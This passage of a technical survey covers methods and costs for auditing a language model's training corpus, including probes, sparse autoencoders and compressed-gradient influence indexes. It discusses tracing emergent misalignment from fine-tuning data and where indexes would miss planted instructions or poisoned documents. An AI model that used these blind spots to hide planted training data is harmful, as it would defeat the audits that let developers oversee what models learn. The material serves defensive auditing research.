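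The activations can come from a small model built for the purpose. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained a model with 224 million parameters and fitted a probe to it that marks medical text token by token. The probe's F1 score was 0.894, compared with 0.812 for a probe on an off-the-shelf model with 395 million parameters. Scanning the reference model's corpus this way would take 9 × 10^21 operations, or 0.07% of training compute. Marking individual tokens is useful because a model can learn from short stretches of text. GPT-2, for example, picked up basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, removing medical tokens damaged a model's knowledge of biology less than removing whole documents did, for the same loss of medical knowledge.

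Measuring how the audited model itself represents a trait requires activations from that model. A forward pass over the corpus with the full-sized model uses a third of training compute. The pass can stop at the probe's layer, so a probe halfway through the model would use about a sixth. A single pass can score any number of directions.

An auditor who later thinks of a new direction to check has to run the model over the corpus again, unless the activations were saved. Saving one average activation of 10,000 numbers per document would take 400 terabytes. Keeping only the 500 main directions would reduce that to 20 terabytes, but could lose a trait whose direction lay mostly outside them. Averaging also dilutes short passages. A 20-token instruction hidden in a 1,000-token document contributes only 2% of the average.

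### From influence functions to projections

A probe score measures what a document contains, not what it contributed to the model. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, connects the two by simplifying the influence function.

They begin by replacing the usual query gradient, which is tied to one particular answer, with the gradient of the trait's score, v · a, where v is the trait's direction and a is the activations on a test prompt. The auditor can then ask about sycophancy in general instead of the exact words of one sycophantic answer. This method, Concept Influence, still needs gradients and costs as much as an ordinary influence function. The simplifications are as follows:

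1. Treat the curvature matrix as the identity, which leaves the dot product of two gradients.
2. Write both gradients in terms of the layer's activations. Let J be the matrix that records how each activation responds to each parameter, and let d be the change in activations that would lower the model's error on the training document. The score is then v · (J_query J_document^T) d.
3. Treat the product of the two J matrices as the identity too, which leaves v · d.
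4. Estimate d by comparing the activations on the training answer with the activations on the answer the model would have written itself. The score becomes v · (a_training − a_own). This is Projection Difference, a method from earlier work at Anthropic.
5. Leave out the model's own answer. What remains is v · a_training, an ordinary probe score, which Kowal and colleagues call Vector Filter.

Kowal and colleagues describe the last two scores as first-order approximations of Concept Influence. That is a fair description of how they are derived, but the derivation doesn't bound the error at any step. Ignoring curvature reversed the ranking of the two documents in the earlier two-parameter example. The scores also leave out the model's own answer, so a document can score highly even if the model already writes that way and would learn little from it.

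On 1,000 training examples, the influence function took 1,161 seconds, Projection Difference 142 and Vector Filter 57, so Vector Filter was about 20 times as fast as the influence function. The comparison excludes the time spent inverting the curvature matrix, so if anything it understates the speedup. Skipping the backward pass reduces the number of operations by only a factor of three, however. The rest of the speedup probably comes from avoiding the extra work of handling full gradients, and a well-optimised gradient method might reduce some of that work.

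To test accuracy, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on four datasets in which half the examples were harmless and the rest contained malicious opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mathematical mistakes. Such narrow training can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. The researchers ranked the examples by how much each seemed to contribute to an "evil" trait, removed the highest-ranked ones, retrained, and had another model rate the result.

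Probe scores beat ordinary influence functions on the opinions and the medical advice, where the harmful examples resemble the behaviour they cause. On the mathematical mistakes, Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples, and Projection Difference was less reliable than influence functions. Concept Influence, with full gradients, did best on all four datasets.

Vector Filter also worked well on OASST1, a collection of more than 10,000 conversation trees written by people, of which 2–3% is toxic. Training a related model on all the English data raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an "evil" score of 0.8.

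So the scores that take little compute work best when the documents responsible for a behaviour resemble that behaviour, which is also when an auditor could most easily have guessed what to search for. All these tests used fine-tuning data, and a pretraining corpus contains a much wider range of text.

### Listing the features in a corpus

An auditor must choose a trait before using a probe, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns a list of features from the activations. Its encoder turns a layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from that list. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises non-zero numbers, so only a few features are active for any token. This suits language because, as *Position* (2025) points out, a dataset covers many concepts but a single sentence usually involves very few. Researchers, or language models working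 for them, name each feature by looking at the passages that activate it most.

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes documents by 65,536 features taken from Llama 3.3 70B, then uses these features to compare datasets, find features that occur together, and cluster and retrieve documents. Scanning a whole training corpus this way would produce a table of which features occur in which documents.

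Most of the compute goes to running the model that supplies the activations. By the formula at the start of this section, reading the reference model's corpus with a 9-billion-parameter model would take 3% of training compute, and a 70-billion-parameter model would take 23%. The autoencoder's encoder adds little, since with 10,000 activations and 65,536 features it needs about 1.3 billion operations per token, compared with 140 billion for the 70-billion-parameter model. Rathi and Radford call running a 9-billion-parameter model's autoencoder over a whole corpus "prohibitively expensive", but the largest model they trained had 1.8 billion parameters, so the scan would have taken 1.7 times as much compute as training it. Their objection is much weaker for a frontier developer, whose scan would take 3% of training compute.

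Storage depends on how much detail the auditor keeps. At four bytes per entry, storing 50 features for every token of the reference model's corpus would take 4,000 terabytes, while storing only the 100 strongest features for each document would take 8 terabytes.

Rathi and Radford avoided the full scan by running the autoencoder only on a sample. They had language models describe its features and picked out 600 medical ones. A token counted as medical if it activated at least two of these very strongly, or if it activated one at all and was next to a token already marked as medical. They used these labels to train the 224-million-parameter classifier described above, which takes about a fortieth as much compute to run as the 9-billion-parameter model. The classifier can find only medical text, so this method doesn't produce the list of everything else in the corpus that a full autoencoder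 scan would.

Training the autoencoder on less data also saves compute, but according to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without learning features that another training run would reproduce. Two auditors could therefore get different lists from the same corpus. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) trains autoencoders on chunks of text instead of single tokens, which should make the stored table much smaller, although the underlying model still has to process every token.

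Researchers can also use features to trace a behaviour back to text. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, studied an OpenAI model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on false health information. They collected 35 pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts and estimated how much each feature had contributed to the bad ones. Their autoencoders typically have 2 million features, too many to test one at a time, so they used gradients to approximate the effect of setting each feature to its average value. The feature with the highest estimated contribution responded to provocative, outraged writing, and strengthening it in a well-behaved model increased misalignment by 53%.

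They then searched WebText, an older OpenAI collection of web pages, for the passages that activated this feature most, and found mainly heated political argument. With a stored table of features, an auditor could do the same across a whole training corpus at almost no cost, though, as with text search, a match wouldn't show causation.

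## How per-document gradients are compressed

Estimating how a document affected the model requires the document's gradient, which takes up 200 gigabytes in the reference model. Compression methods reduce each gradient to a record of a few kilobytes to a few megabytes. The compression happens before anyone knows what auditors will ask, so it can't keep only the parts of the gradient that matter for one question.

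Most of a language model's parameters belong to linear layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by a matrix. A layer's inputs and the error signals that come back to its outputs are enough to reconstruct its gradient. For a single token, the entry linking input j to output i is the error at i times the input at j, and a document's gradient is the sum over its tokens:

G = e_1 a_1^T + e_2 a_2^T + ...

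Here a_t is the list of inputs at token t, e_t is the list of errors, and e_t a_t^T is the matrix of every error multiplied by every input. Most compression methods use this structure.

### EK-FAC and recomputed gradients

At Anthropic in 2023, Grosse and colleagues stored no document gradients at all. What they made cheap was the curvature. A layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has 100 million parameters, so its curvature matrix has 10^16 entries. EK-FAC starts from two much smaller matrices. One, A, records how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other, S, does the same for its error signals. Each has 100 million entries. If inputs and errors were independent, the curvature matrix would consist of every product of an entry of A and an entry of S. Inverting it would then only require inverting A and S. For a gradient matrix V, the result is

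S^-1 V A^-1

Inputs and errors aren't independent, so EK-FAC adds a correction. Pairing each principal direction of A with each principal direction of S gives 100 million directions in the layer's parameter space. EK-FAC keeps these directions but measures the average squared gradient along each one, instead of assuming it equals the product of two separate averages. To apply the damped inverse to a gradient, EK-FAC divides the gradient's component along each direction by that direction's measured average plus the damping.

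Grosse and colleagues multiplied each query gradient by the inverse curvature, then took its dot product with each training sequence's gradient. They recomputed the training gradients instead of saving them because reading a full gradient from disk takes longer than computing it again. To let many queries share one pass over the training data, they approximated each query's gradient matrix in each layer by a matrix of rank 32, which can be stored as the product of a matrix with 32 columns and one with 32 rows. The approximation barely changed the dot products.

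They also tried using a keyword search to pick 10,000 candidate sequences per query, so that they only had to compute gradients for those. This saved a lot of computation but biased the results, because the search would miss any document that shaped an answer without sharing its words. Some of the most interesting cases were documents like this.

Stored indexes have since replaced recomputation for auditors who repeatedly ask new questions. The curvature approximation is still used as a standard for judging compressed methods and as a component of one of the newest.

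### TRAK and random projection

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, took the other route and stored a compressed gradient for every training example. The compression multiplies the gradient by a random matrix P with k rows, so each of the k stored numbers is a random weighted sum of all the gradient's entries. Query gradients go through the same matrix. The influence function then becomes

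influence ≈ (P g_query) · (P × curvature × P^T)^-1 · (P g_document)

The matrix to invert is now only k by k. TRAK also approximates the model's output as a linear function of its parameters, and averages its results over a few trained models.

Random projection doesn't drop any particular direction, but it mixes all of them together. Two unrelated gradients, whose true dot product is zero, will have a small random one after projection. With 4,096 stored numbers, its typical size is 1/64 of the product of the two lengths. That sounds harmless, but in a corpus of 20 billion unrelated documents the luckiest would reach about a tenth. A document whose true similarity to the query is 0.05 would be lost among them. (This leaves curvature aside.)

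*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) examines TRAK's approximations separately and finds that projection clearly distorts the ranking when k is small. The top-ranked training example matched exactly 68% of the time with 1,350 stored numbers and 26% of the time with 450. The approximations before projection preserved much more of the ranking.

However, a larger k requires more storage and computation. For a model with 8 billion parameters and a k of about 4,000, a dense random matrix takes up 128 terabytes, according to *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024). Multiplying by such a matrix is also slow. With 4,096 rows, it takes 8 × 10^14 operations for the reference model and a 1,000-token document, more than the 6 × 10^14 needed to compute the gradient. TRAK's software uses a structured random matrix that is faster and takes almost no storage, but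 the software still has to form the full gradient before compressing it.

TRAK also performed poorly on large collections. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, used it to find sentences that state a given fact. With 300 distractors per fact, as in earlier tests, their version scored 0.401, on a scale where 1 means a correct sentence always ranks first. Among 19.6 million sentences, it scored 0.001. They attributed this mostly to the output measure TRAK differentiates and to its lack of adjustment for gradient length.

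### Projecting a layer from both sides

LoGra, the method that Choe and colleagues introduced, has largely replaced TRAK's projection for language models. It compresses the inputs and the error signals separately, before multiplying them together:

projected G = (P_out e_1)(P_in a_1)^T + (P_out e_2)(P_in a_2)^T + ...

For example, suppose a layer has four inputs and four outputs, and a document has two tokens. The first token has inputs (3, 1, 1, 2) and errors (1, 1, 0, 1), and the second has inputs (0, 2, 0, −1) and errors (0, 0, 1, 1). The full gradient has 16 entries.

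To compress the inputs, take dot products with two random rows of signs, say (1, 1, −1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, 1). The first token's inputs become (5, 5) and the second's become (1, −3). Two more random rows, (1, −1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, −1), turn the errors into (1, 1) and (2, 0). The projected gradient then has two rows:

- 1 × (5, 5) + 2 × (1, −3) = (7, −1)
- 1 × (5, 5) + 0 × (1, −3) = (5, 5)

LoGra gets the same four numbers as multiplying the full gradient by the sign rows on both sides, without having to form that gradient.

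The savings are much larger in a real layer. Projecting the gradient of a layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs down to a 32-by-32 matrix takes two random matrices with 320,000 entries each, while a dense projection to the same 1,024 numbers would need about 100 billion entries. For the 8-billion-parameter model, LoGra's projection matrices take up 1 gigabyte instead of 128 terabytes, according to Choe and colleagues.

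The method is also easy to add to existing code. Choe and colleagues attach a small side branch to each layer, which compresses the layer's inputs, passes them through a 32-by-32 matrix of zeros, and expands the result. Because the matrix is all zeros, the branch doesn't change what the model computes. But ordinary backpropagation still produces a gradient for the matrix, which is the projected gradient that LoGra stores.

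Grosse and colleagues could split a sequence's influence between its tokens and see roughly which phrases mattered. LoGra sums over tokens and stores one total per layer for each document, so an auditor who wants to know which paragraph was responsible has to recompute the gradients for the top-ranked documents. This takes little compute for a few hundred documents.

LoGra's projection rows needn't be random. Choe and colleagues also tried using the main principal directions of the layer's inputs and errors. Their argument for this starts from damping. In the influence function, damping shrinks the contribution of a direction with curvature c, relative to what it would be without damping, by a factor of

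c / (c + damping)

With a damping of 1, a direction with curvature 100 keeps 99% of its contribution, while one with curvature 0.01 keeps 1%. Damping therefore already removes most of the weak directions' contribution, and projection can be seen as removing the rest. This is a good reason to keep the strongest directions, but a weaker reason to use random projection, which doesn't favour strong directions over weak ones.

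### TrackStar's corrections

TrackStar, from Chang and colleagues, uses the same two-sided projection but adds several corrections so that the rankings hold up in a large corpus. For an 8-billion-parameter model, it stores 65,536 numbers per document:

record = R^(-1/2) P (gradient / √V), rescaled to length 1

V is the average squared gradient of each parameter, which the training software already tracks. Dividing the gradient by the square root of V stops a few parameters with unusually large gradients from dominating the sums. The division comes before projection because projection mixes every parameter's gradient into every stored number.

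Unusually, Chang and colleagues calculate R, the curvature matrix in the projected space, as a weighted average of one matrix from the training documents and another from the queries, with 90% or 99% of the weight on the queries. Without the query matrix, documents that merely resembled the questions' template kept ranking near the top. Including it reduces the influence of roughly 1,000 of the 65,536 components, the ones that all the questions have in common. But it also makes R depend on the kind of question. An auditor who moves from questions about facts to questions about tone would need a new R and would have to rescale every document's record, which means reading the whole index again but not recomputing the gradients.

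The last correction rescales each gradient to length 1, so that documents with very large gradients don't come up for almost every query. *GraSS* (Hu, Melkonian and colleagues, 2025) describes these documents as typically error messages, character codes and repetitive words. Rescaling makes the results more useful, but the score then measures only how closely a document's effect aligns with the query. It no longer shows how large the effect is, even if a strange document really did change the model a lot.

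### Sparse projection

Hu and colleagues' own method, GraSS, speeds up the compression. In a dense random projection, every gradient entry contributes to all k stored numbers. GraSS instead gives each entry a random sign and adds it to just one of those numbers, so the amount of computation no longer grows with k, and entries that are zero can be skipped. Individual documents' gradients often contain many zeros, although a gradient averaged over a batch does not, because different documents have zeros in different places.

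GraSS saves more time by ignoring most parameters. A mask selects some of the gradient's entries, either at random or through a small optimisation meant to preserve the dot products between gradients. Only the selected entries go into the buckets.

For linear layers, a variant called FactGraSS masks the inputs and errors before multiplying them. To store 1,024 numbers for a layer, it picks 64 inputs and 64 outputs, forms the 64-by-64 matrix of products and sorts those 4,096 entries into 1,024 buckets. In a layer with 100 million parameters, this leaves out the gradients of 99.996% of them. In retraining tests on GPT-2 small, FactGraSS was still about as accurate as LoGra. Hu and colleagues say the success of random masks has no theoretical explanation yet.

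Unlike a random projection, which slightly distorts everything, a mask completely hides any change confined to unselected parameters. The change is hidden for every document and query because the same mask is applied to all of them.

On Llama-3.1-8B, FactGraSS compressed gradients 2.7 times as fast as LoGra, but building the whole index was only about 15% faster. Most of the time goes into the model's forward and backward passes, which GraSS can't avoid.

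### LoRIF and low-rank factors

LoGra's accuracy improves as its projected matrices get larger, but so does the amount of data to store and read for every query. Li and colleagues address this in LoRIF by compressing each document's projected matrix a second time. They approximate it as one column multiplied by one row:

projected G ≈ u v^T

For a 32-by-32 matrix, u and v have 32 entries each, so LoRIF stores 64 numbers instead of 1,024. In the example above, the projected gradient had rows (7, −1) and (5, 5). The closest rank-1 matrix has (6, 2) as both rows, which is the column (2, 2) times the row (3, 1). A two-by-two matrix is too small for this to save any space. The approximation retains 80% of the sum of squared entries, but it turns the −1 into a 2 because every row of a rank-1 matrix has to be a multiple of the same row.

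Real gradients lose more than this. At comparable projection sizes, Li and colleagues found that rank-1 factors retained 30–39% of the squared size for GPT-2 small and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, and 55–74% for the 70-billion-parameter Apertus. Storing four columns and four rows raises these figures to 49–68% and 77–94%, but takes four times the storage.

The factorization loses over half of each gradient, but the space it saves can be used for a larger projection. For example, 1,024 numbers per layer can store either a full 32-by-32 matrix or the rank-1 factors of a 512-by-512 matrix. In Li and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2 small, the larger projection with lower rank worked better. They recommend making the projection as large as possible first and raising the rank only if there is still room.

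A rank-1 factor keeps only the strongest pattern in each layer. If a long, otherwise ordinary web page contains one short planted instruction, the page's main subject may determine u and v, and most of the instruction's contribution may be lost. A higher rank would make this less likely.

### The Woodbury step

Larger projections also have the problem of requiring larger curvature matrices. When the gradient for one layer of GPT-2 small is projected to about 147,000 numbers, its curvature matrix takes up over 80 gigabytes.

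Li and colleagues avoid ever forming this matrix. They treat the documents' projected gradients as the rows of one tall matrix and use a truncated singular value decomposition to find the r directions in which these gradients are largest overall. Each direction v_i has a strength σ_i^2, the sum of the squared gradients along it. The curvature matrix is then approximately the sum of these r directions, weighted by strength, plus the damping. A standard formula called the Woodbury identity gives the inverse of such a matrix directly. Substituting it into the influence function and simplifying gives

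influence ≈ (1/damping) × [g_query · g_document − Σ_i w_i (v_i · g_query)(v_i · g_document)]

where w_i = σ_i^2 / (σ_i^2 + damping)

The calculation starts from the plain dot product and subtracts most of the part that lies along the strong directions.

In the two-parameter example from the discussion of influence functions, the curvatures were 100 and 1, the damping was 1, and the query gradient was (1, 1). Document A had gradient (1, 1) and document B had (3, 0). Suppose the approximation keeps only the first direction, so r is 1 and w is 100/101. Document A then scores 2 − 0.99 = 1.01, and document B scores 3 − 2.97 = 0.03. Their exact scores were 0.51 and 0.03. The approximation correctly ranks A above B, whereas the plain dot product ranked B first. But A's score is about twice as high as it should be, because the approximation treats the second direction as having no curvature.

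Truncation leaves a document's gradient unchanged along weak directions and tends to overstate the document's effect there. Li and colleagues' released code has an option that reduces this error by assigning the same average curvature to all the discarded directions.

The projection has to come first, because the Woodbury step would otherwise have to work with all 100 million entries of a large layer's gradient. Any method that produces a projected matrix for each layer can do this projection. When Li and colleagues applied GraSS-style masks before LoRIF, the compression steps ran about 1.4 times as fast. Accuracy hardly changed at the larger of two storage sizes if they used a learned mask, but it fell at the smaller size.

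### EOGP and one-bit storage

The newest of these methods, EOGP, chooses its directions more carefully and then stores them very crudely. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, compress each layer in four steps:

1. Divide the gradient along each EK-FAC direction by the square root of that direction's curvature plus damping. Queries get the same treatment.
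2. Keep the 262,144 directions with the highest curvature.
3. Use principal component analysis on a sample of training gradients to find the combinations of these directions that vary most, and keep, for example, the top 2,048.
4. For each of these coordinates, store only whether it is positive or negative. Add one number for the whole layer, the average size of the coordinates.

The first step moves the curvature out of the influence function and into the stored record. In the two-parameter example, the square roots are about 10.05 and 1.41, so the query and document A both become (0.10, 0.71), and document B becomes (0.30, 0). The query's plain dot products with A and B are now 0.51 and 0.03, the same as the exact influence scores.

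The third step is needed because EK-FAC's directions, which it builds from separate statistics for inputs and errors, don't quite match the directions in which real gradients vary. Heo and colleagues prove that principal components of gradients rescaled in this way are, in a certain worst-case sense, the best linear summary of a given size. The full calculation is impossible for a large model, so steps 2 and 3 approximate it.

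The fourth step, one-bit storage, keeps each number's sign and replaces its size with the average size. In the tiny layer, the numbers 7, −1, 5 and 5 have an average size of 4.5, so they are read back as 4.5, −4.5, 4.5 and 4.5. The squared error is 19 out of 100, close to the 20 for the rank-1 version. The rank-1 version gave the −1 the wrong sign, while one-bit storage keeps its sign but makes it as large as the other numbers.

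The two methods also take almost the same space for a 1,024-entry matrix:

| Form of storage | What it holds | Bytes | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1,024 numbers of 16 bits | 2,048 | almost nothing |
| Rank-4 factors | 256 numbers of 16 bits | 512 | patterns beyond the four strongest |
| Rank-1 factors | 64 numbers of 16 bits | 128 | all but the strongest pattern |
| One bit per entry | 1,024 signs and one 16-bit scale | 130 | differences in size within the layer |

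If the reference model had 1,000 layers of 100 million parameters each, a document's record would take about 2 megabytes stored in full and 130 kilobytes in either of the smallest forms.

One-bit storage works badly when a few coordinates are much larger than the rest. For example, (100, 1, 1, 1) would become four copies of 25.75, which erases the difference between the first coordinate and the others. Heo and colleagues suggest that the rescaling in step 1 prevents this by making the coordinates more even. On GPT-2, EOGP's one-bit scores had a correlation of about 0.9 with its own 16-bit scores. For LoGra with random projection, the correlation was 0.60 at the smallest size they tested and 0.09 at a size eight times larger. An auditor therefore can't shrink an existing LoGra index simply by keeping its signs.

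Queries keep full precision because there are few of them. Computing the score means multiplying each query coordinate by the corresponding stored sign, summing the results within each layer, and multiplying each layer's sum by that layer's scale.

### What principal components leave out

Steps 2 and 3 of EOGP permanently discard directions, choosing which to keep based on what is common in the training data. This is reasonable for explaining typical behaviour, but more worrying for an audit that looks for something rare. In experiments on OLMo 2 models, Heo and colleagues chose the principal components using 10,000 fine-tuning conversations. If an auditor took 10,000 random documents from a corpus of 20 billion with 100 planted ones, the chance of including any planted document would be about 1 in 20,000, so the index would almost certainly use directions that no planted document had helped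 to choose.

A planted document could still show up if its gradient overlapped with common directions, as the gradients of most text probably do to some extent, but the index would lose whatever makes the document unusual. The rest of the corpus also constrains the model only weakly in low-curvature directions, so the directions that step 2 drops may be the ones in which an odd document moves the model most.

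LoRIF also uses its documents' main directions, but only to approximate the curvature, so the stored factors can still contain a rare direction if it is strong enough within the document. Heo and colleagues also offer a variant, EOGP-R, that replaces the principal components with a random projection. This avoids choosing the final directions from a sample, although step 2 still selects coordinates by curvature. They introduced the variant to save space, because the principal-component matrix that converts 262,144 coordinates into 2,048 takes up about a gigabyte per layer and grows with the number of coordinates kept.

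### Software

Anyone can now use most of these methods without writing the gradient code. Choe and colleagues released the LogIX software along with LoGra. Kronfluence computes EK-FAC influence, and Heo and colleagues used it to compute their curvature statistics. Bergson stores full or projected gradients for auditors to reuse, and it can record them during training through Hugging Face's widely used training program.

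The most recent library, dattri-LLM, supports several kinds of projection, including GraSS, along with EK-FAC and methods that follow the model through training. Its main addition is a way to save computation without any further approximation. The dot product of two documents' gradients in a layer can be calculated directly from their inputs and errors:

G · G' = Σ_t Σ_s (a_t · a'_s)(e_t · e'_s)

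The direct calculation compares every token of one document with every token of the other without forming either gradient. For 1,000-token texts and a layer with 10,000 inputs and outputs, it takes about 2 × 10^10 multiplications per pair. Forming a document's gradient takes 10^11 multiplications, but each comparison after that takes only 10^8. The direct calculation therefore needs less computation only for up to about five queries. The software estimates the computation both methods need for each layer and chooses the one that needs less.

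Liu and colleagues, who developed dattri-LLM, report that it processes text 3.2 times as fast on average as the fastest competing library and can handle a 110-billion-parameter model on four H200 processors. They say that Kronfluence can't project gradients or reuse stored ones, and that LogIX can't split a model's parameters across processors as very large models require. According to them, Bergson can do all three, but it forms full gradients even when a calculation doesn't need them.

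## Compute, storage and query costs compared with training

For the reference model, building an index of compressed gradients would cost several hundred times as much as building a text index. The table gives estimated build, storage and query costs for each kind of method. Percentages are shares of the model's training cost, which is 8.9 million H100-hours or about $18 million. Storage percentages cover one year at an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, a typical cloud price. Disks fast enough for frequent queries cost more. Every figure is an extrapolation, and the last column gives its main assumptions.

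| Method | Build | Storage | Query | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text index | 0.1% | 35–144 TB (0.05–0.2% a year) | seconds | Index size grows in proportion to the text; build cost is for an FM-index |
| Small-model scan | 0.9–2.3% | 4 TB (under 0.01% a year) | almost nothing for stored labels; another scan for a new label | Published speeds hold; labels take 200 bytes per document |
| Activation probe on the audited model | 17–33% | 20–400 TB (0.03–0.5% a year) | almost nothing if the activations were saved | Operation counts only; one average activation per document |
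| Compressed gradients | 60–100% | 1.9–4.8 PB (2.5–6.4% a year) | 0.004% per 1,000 queries | Time grows with parameters × tokens, storage with documents |
| EK-FAC with recomputation | 0.1% | 2 TB (under 0.01% a year) | 67–100% or more per batch | Curvature fitted in two passes over 10 million documents; 18 bytes per parameter, as for GPT-2 small |
| Retraining | nothing | 0.2 TB per model | 100% per set of documents removed | One training run per set |

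### The gradient pass

Compressing a gradient doesn't reduce the work of computing it. Li and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that building an index "still requires a gradient pass over the attribution corpus". In their measurements on a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, LoGra and LoRIF both took 68 hours to index 2.2 million fine-tuning examples. The LoRIF index took up 81 gibibytes, compared with 1,639 for LoGra, and a batch of 1,000 queries took 36 seconds, compared with 782.

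According to a June 2024 estimate, the most efficient influence-function methods need about as much compute as pretraining. The estimate still holds, although compression has improved a lot since then.

In principle, the gradient pass can take a third less compute than training, because methods like LoGra need only the layers' inputs and error signals and can skip computing the change to each parameter. That leaves 8 × 10^24 operations for the reference model. Liu and colleagues measured a smaller saving on a model with 410 million parameters, where jobs that computed the parameter changes took only 7–19% longer than jobs that skipped them.

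Timings on larger models give similar answers. Heo and colleagues took 0.247 seconds per document to build an EOGP index for a 32-billion-parameter model on one B200 processor, with documents of about 500 tokens. The reference model's documents are twice as long, and it has about three times as many parameters, so each document would take

0.247 × 2 × (100/32) = 1.54 seconds

and 20 billion documents would take 8.6 million processor-hours. The next table scales up two other measurements in the same way.

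| Measured by | Model | Measurement | Scaled to the reference model | Share of training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 70 billion parameters | 186 hours on two H200s for 3.8 million examples of up to 512 tokens | at least 5.5 million H200-hours | at least 61% |
| Liu and colleagues | 110 billion parameters | 6.9 sequences of 512 tokens per second on four H200s | 5.7 million H200-hours | 64% |
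| Heo and colleagues | 32 billion parameters | 0.247 seconds per 500-token document on one B200 | 8.6 million B200-hours | 96% |

The H200 computes at the same speed as the H100 but has more memory, so its hours are comparable with the training hours. At $2 each, they come to about $11 million. The B200's rated speed is roughly twice as high and it costs more per hour, so the 96% figure understates the cost of the EOGP index. The EOGP timing also leaves out fitting the curvature statistics. Li and colleagues' figure is a minimum because many of their examples were probably shorter than 512 tokens. Liu and colleagues timed a job that compared 512 sequences with four queries and saved no index.

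Chang and colleagues used TrackStar to index a whole pretraining corpus of 160 billion tokens in 365 million web documents, for a model with 8 billion parameters. They don't report the compute, but at six operations per parameter per token, one gradient pass would take 7.7 × 10^21 operations. At the speed of Olmo 3's training, that would be about 5,600 H100-hours, or $11,000. By the same rule, training took twice as many operations, because the model went through the corpus twice and the index needs only one pass. Repeating the corpus in training therefore reduces the index's compute relative to training's. But the reference model sees each document only once, and its gradient pass would take about 1,600 times as many operations as TrackStar's.

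EK-FAC with recomputation repeats its pass over the training data for every batch of queries, so an auditor with just two batches would do about as well building an index. Recomputation can also be much slower than the operation count suggests. On GPT-2 small, Li and colleagues built their LoGra indexes in 15 to 37 minutes, while EK-FAC took 20 hours for one batch. Most of that time must have gone into handling full-sized gradients and comparing them with the queries, since computing the gradients takes minutes.

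Retraining takes a full run for each set of documents removed, and one run may not be enough because two models trained on the same data differ by chance. To get reliable reference results for GPT-2 small, Li and colleagues trained five models on each of 100 random halves of the data, or 500 models in all. A newer method, MAGIC, replays training and works backwards through every step to find how each document affected the model's output on a query. This takes the equivalent of three to five training runs, according to the documentation for EleutherAI's attribution library, *Bergson*.

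### Storage and queries

A document's record is the same size however long the document is, because it summarises a sum over all the document's tokens. Storage therefore grows with the number of documents, while compute grows with the number of tokens. Indexing 8,000-token stretches of text instead of single documents would shrink the reference model's index by a factor of eight, but each score would cover about eight unrelated documents.

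Each EOGP record for the 32-billion-parameter model takes up 115.6 kilobytes, or 258 bytes for each of 448 layers. Qwen1.5-110B, which is close in size to the reference model, has 560 such layers. With that many layers, each record would take up 144 kilobytes and the whole index 2.9 petabytes. The matrices that EOGP shares between documents add only 481 gigabytes for the 32-billion-parameter model, and they don't grow with the corpus.

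The other methods produce indexes of similar size. Li and colleagues' smaller index for the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model takes up 334 gibibytes for 3.8 million examples, or 94 kilobytes each. At that rate, 20 billion documents would need 1.9 petabytes. TrackStar's 87-terabyte index uses 238 kilobytes per document, which would require 4.8 petabytes for the same 20 billion documents. Memory limits kept Chang and colleagues from using larger records, although increasing the record size was still improving results for their 8-billion-parameter model.

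The cluster that would need nearly 13 years to read the uncompressed gradients could read the 2.9-petabyte EOGP index in about five minutes.

On Apertus, LoRIF answered a batch of 1,000 queries in 222 seconds. With 20 billion documents instead of 3.8 million, the batch would take about 325 hours on one processor, or 20 minutes on 1,000 processors that each had part of the index on a fast local disk. If the experiment used one H200, those 325 hours would cost about $650, or 65 cents per query. A query run alone would cost more than 65 cents because the program would still have to read the whole index.

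An index of gradients also applies to only one version of a model. If the developer fine-tunes the model again, the stored gradients no longer match its parameters, and an exact audit of the new version requires another pass over the corpus. A text index stays valid for every model trained on the same corpus.

### A smaller stand-in model

An auditor could compute the gradients with a much smaller model trained on the same corpus. By operation count, a model with 1 billion parameters would take 1% of the reference model's compute to train and at most another 1% to index. Developers often train small versions of a model anyway, in which case only the indexing would require extra compute.

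Small models don't always run efficiently, though. With Heo and colleagues' software, a 1-billion-parameter model took 0.056 seconds per document, only 4.4 times as fast as the 32-billion-parameter one. At that speed, processing the reference corpus would take 7% of training hours. With Liu and colleagues' software, a 1.5-billion-parameter model would take 1.6%, close to what the operation count predicts. However, this benchmark didn't save an index. The stand-in also needs less storage. EOGP's records for the 1-billion-parameter model would take up about 0.6 petabytes for the reference corpus.

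In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested whether the same data affects small and large language models in the same way. They trained models of several sizes on ten datasets, including Wikipedia, books and scientific papers, and measured each model's prediction error on six sets of test text. If the effects are the same, a dataset that gives a small model a low error should do the same for a large one.

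The small models' errors mostly tracked those of the large models. When models with 57 million parameters were compared with models with 760 million, which took 175 times as much compute to train, the small models' errors accounted for 99% of the variation in the large models' errors on general web text and on a sentence-completion test, and 97% on a trivia test. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, they accounted for only 65%. Models with 40 million parameters, trained with 1/370 of the compute used for the largest, agreed less closely with the large models on both SQuAD and the trivia test. On sentence completion, some small models' errors tracked those of the large models even though the small models did no better than guessing.

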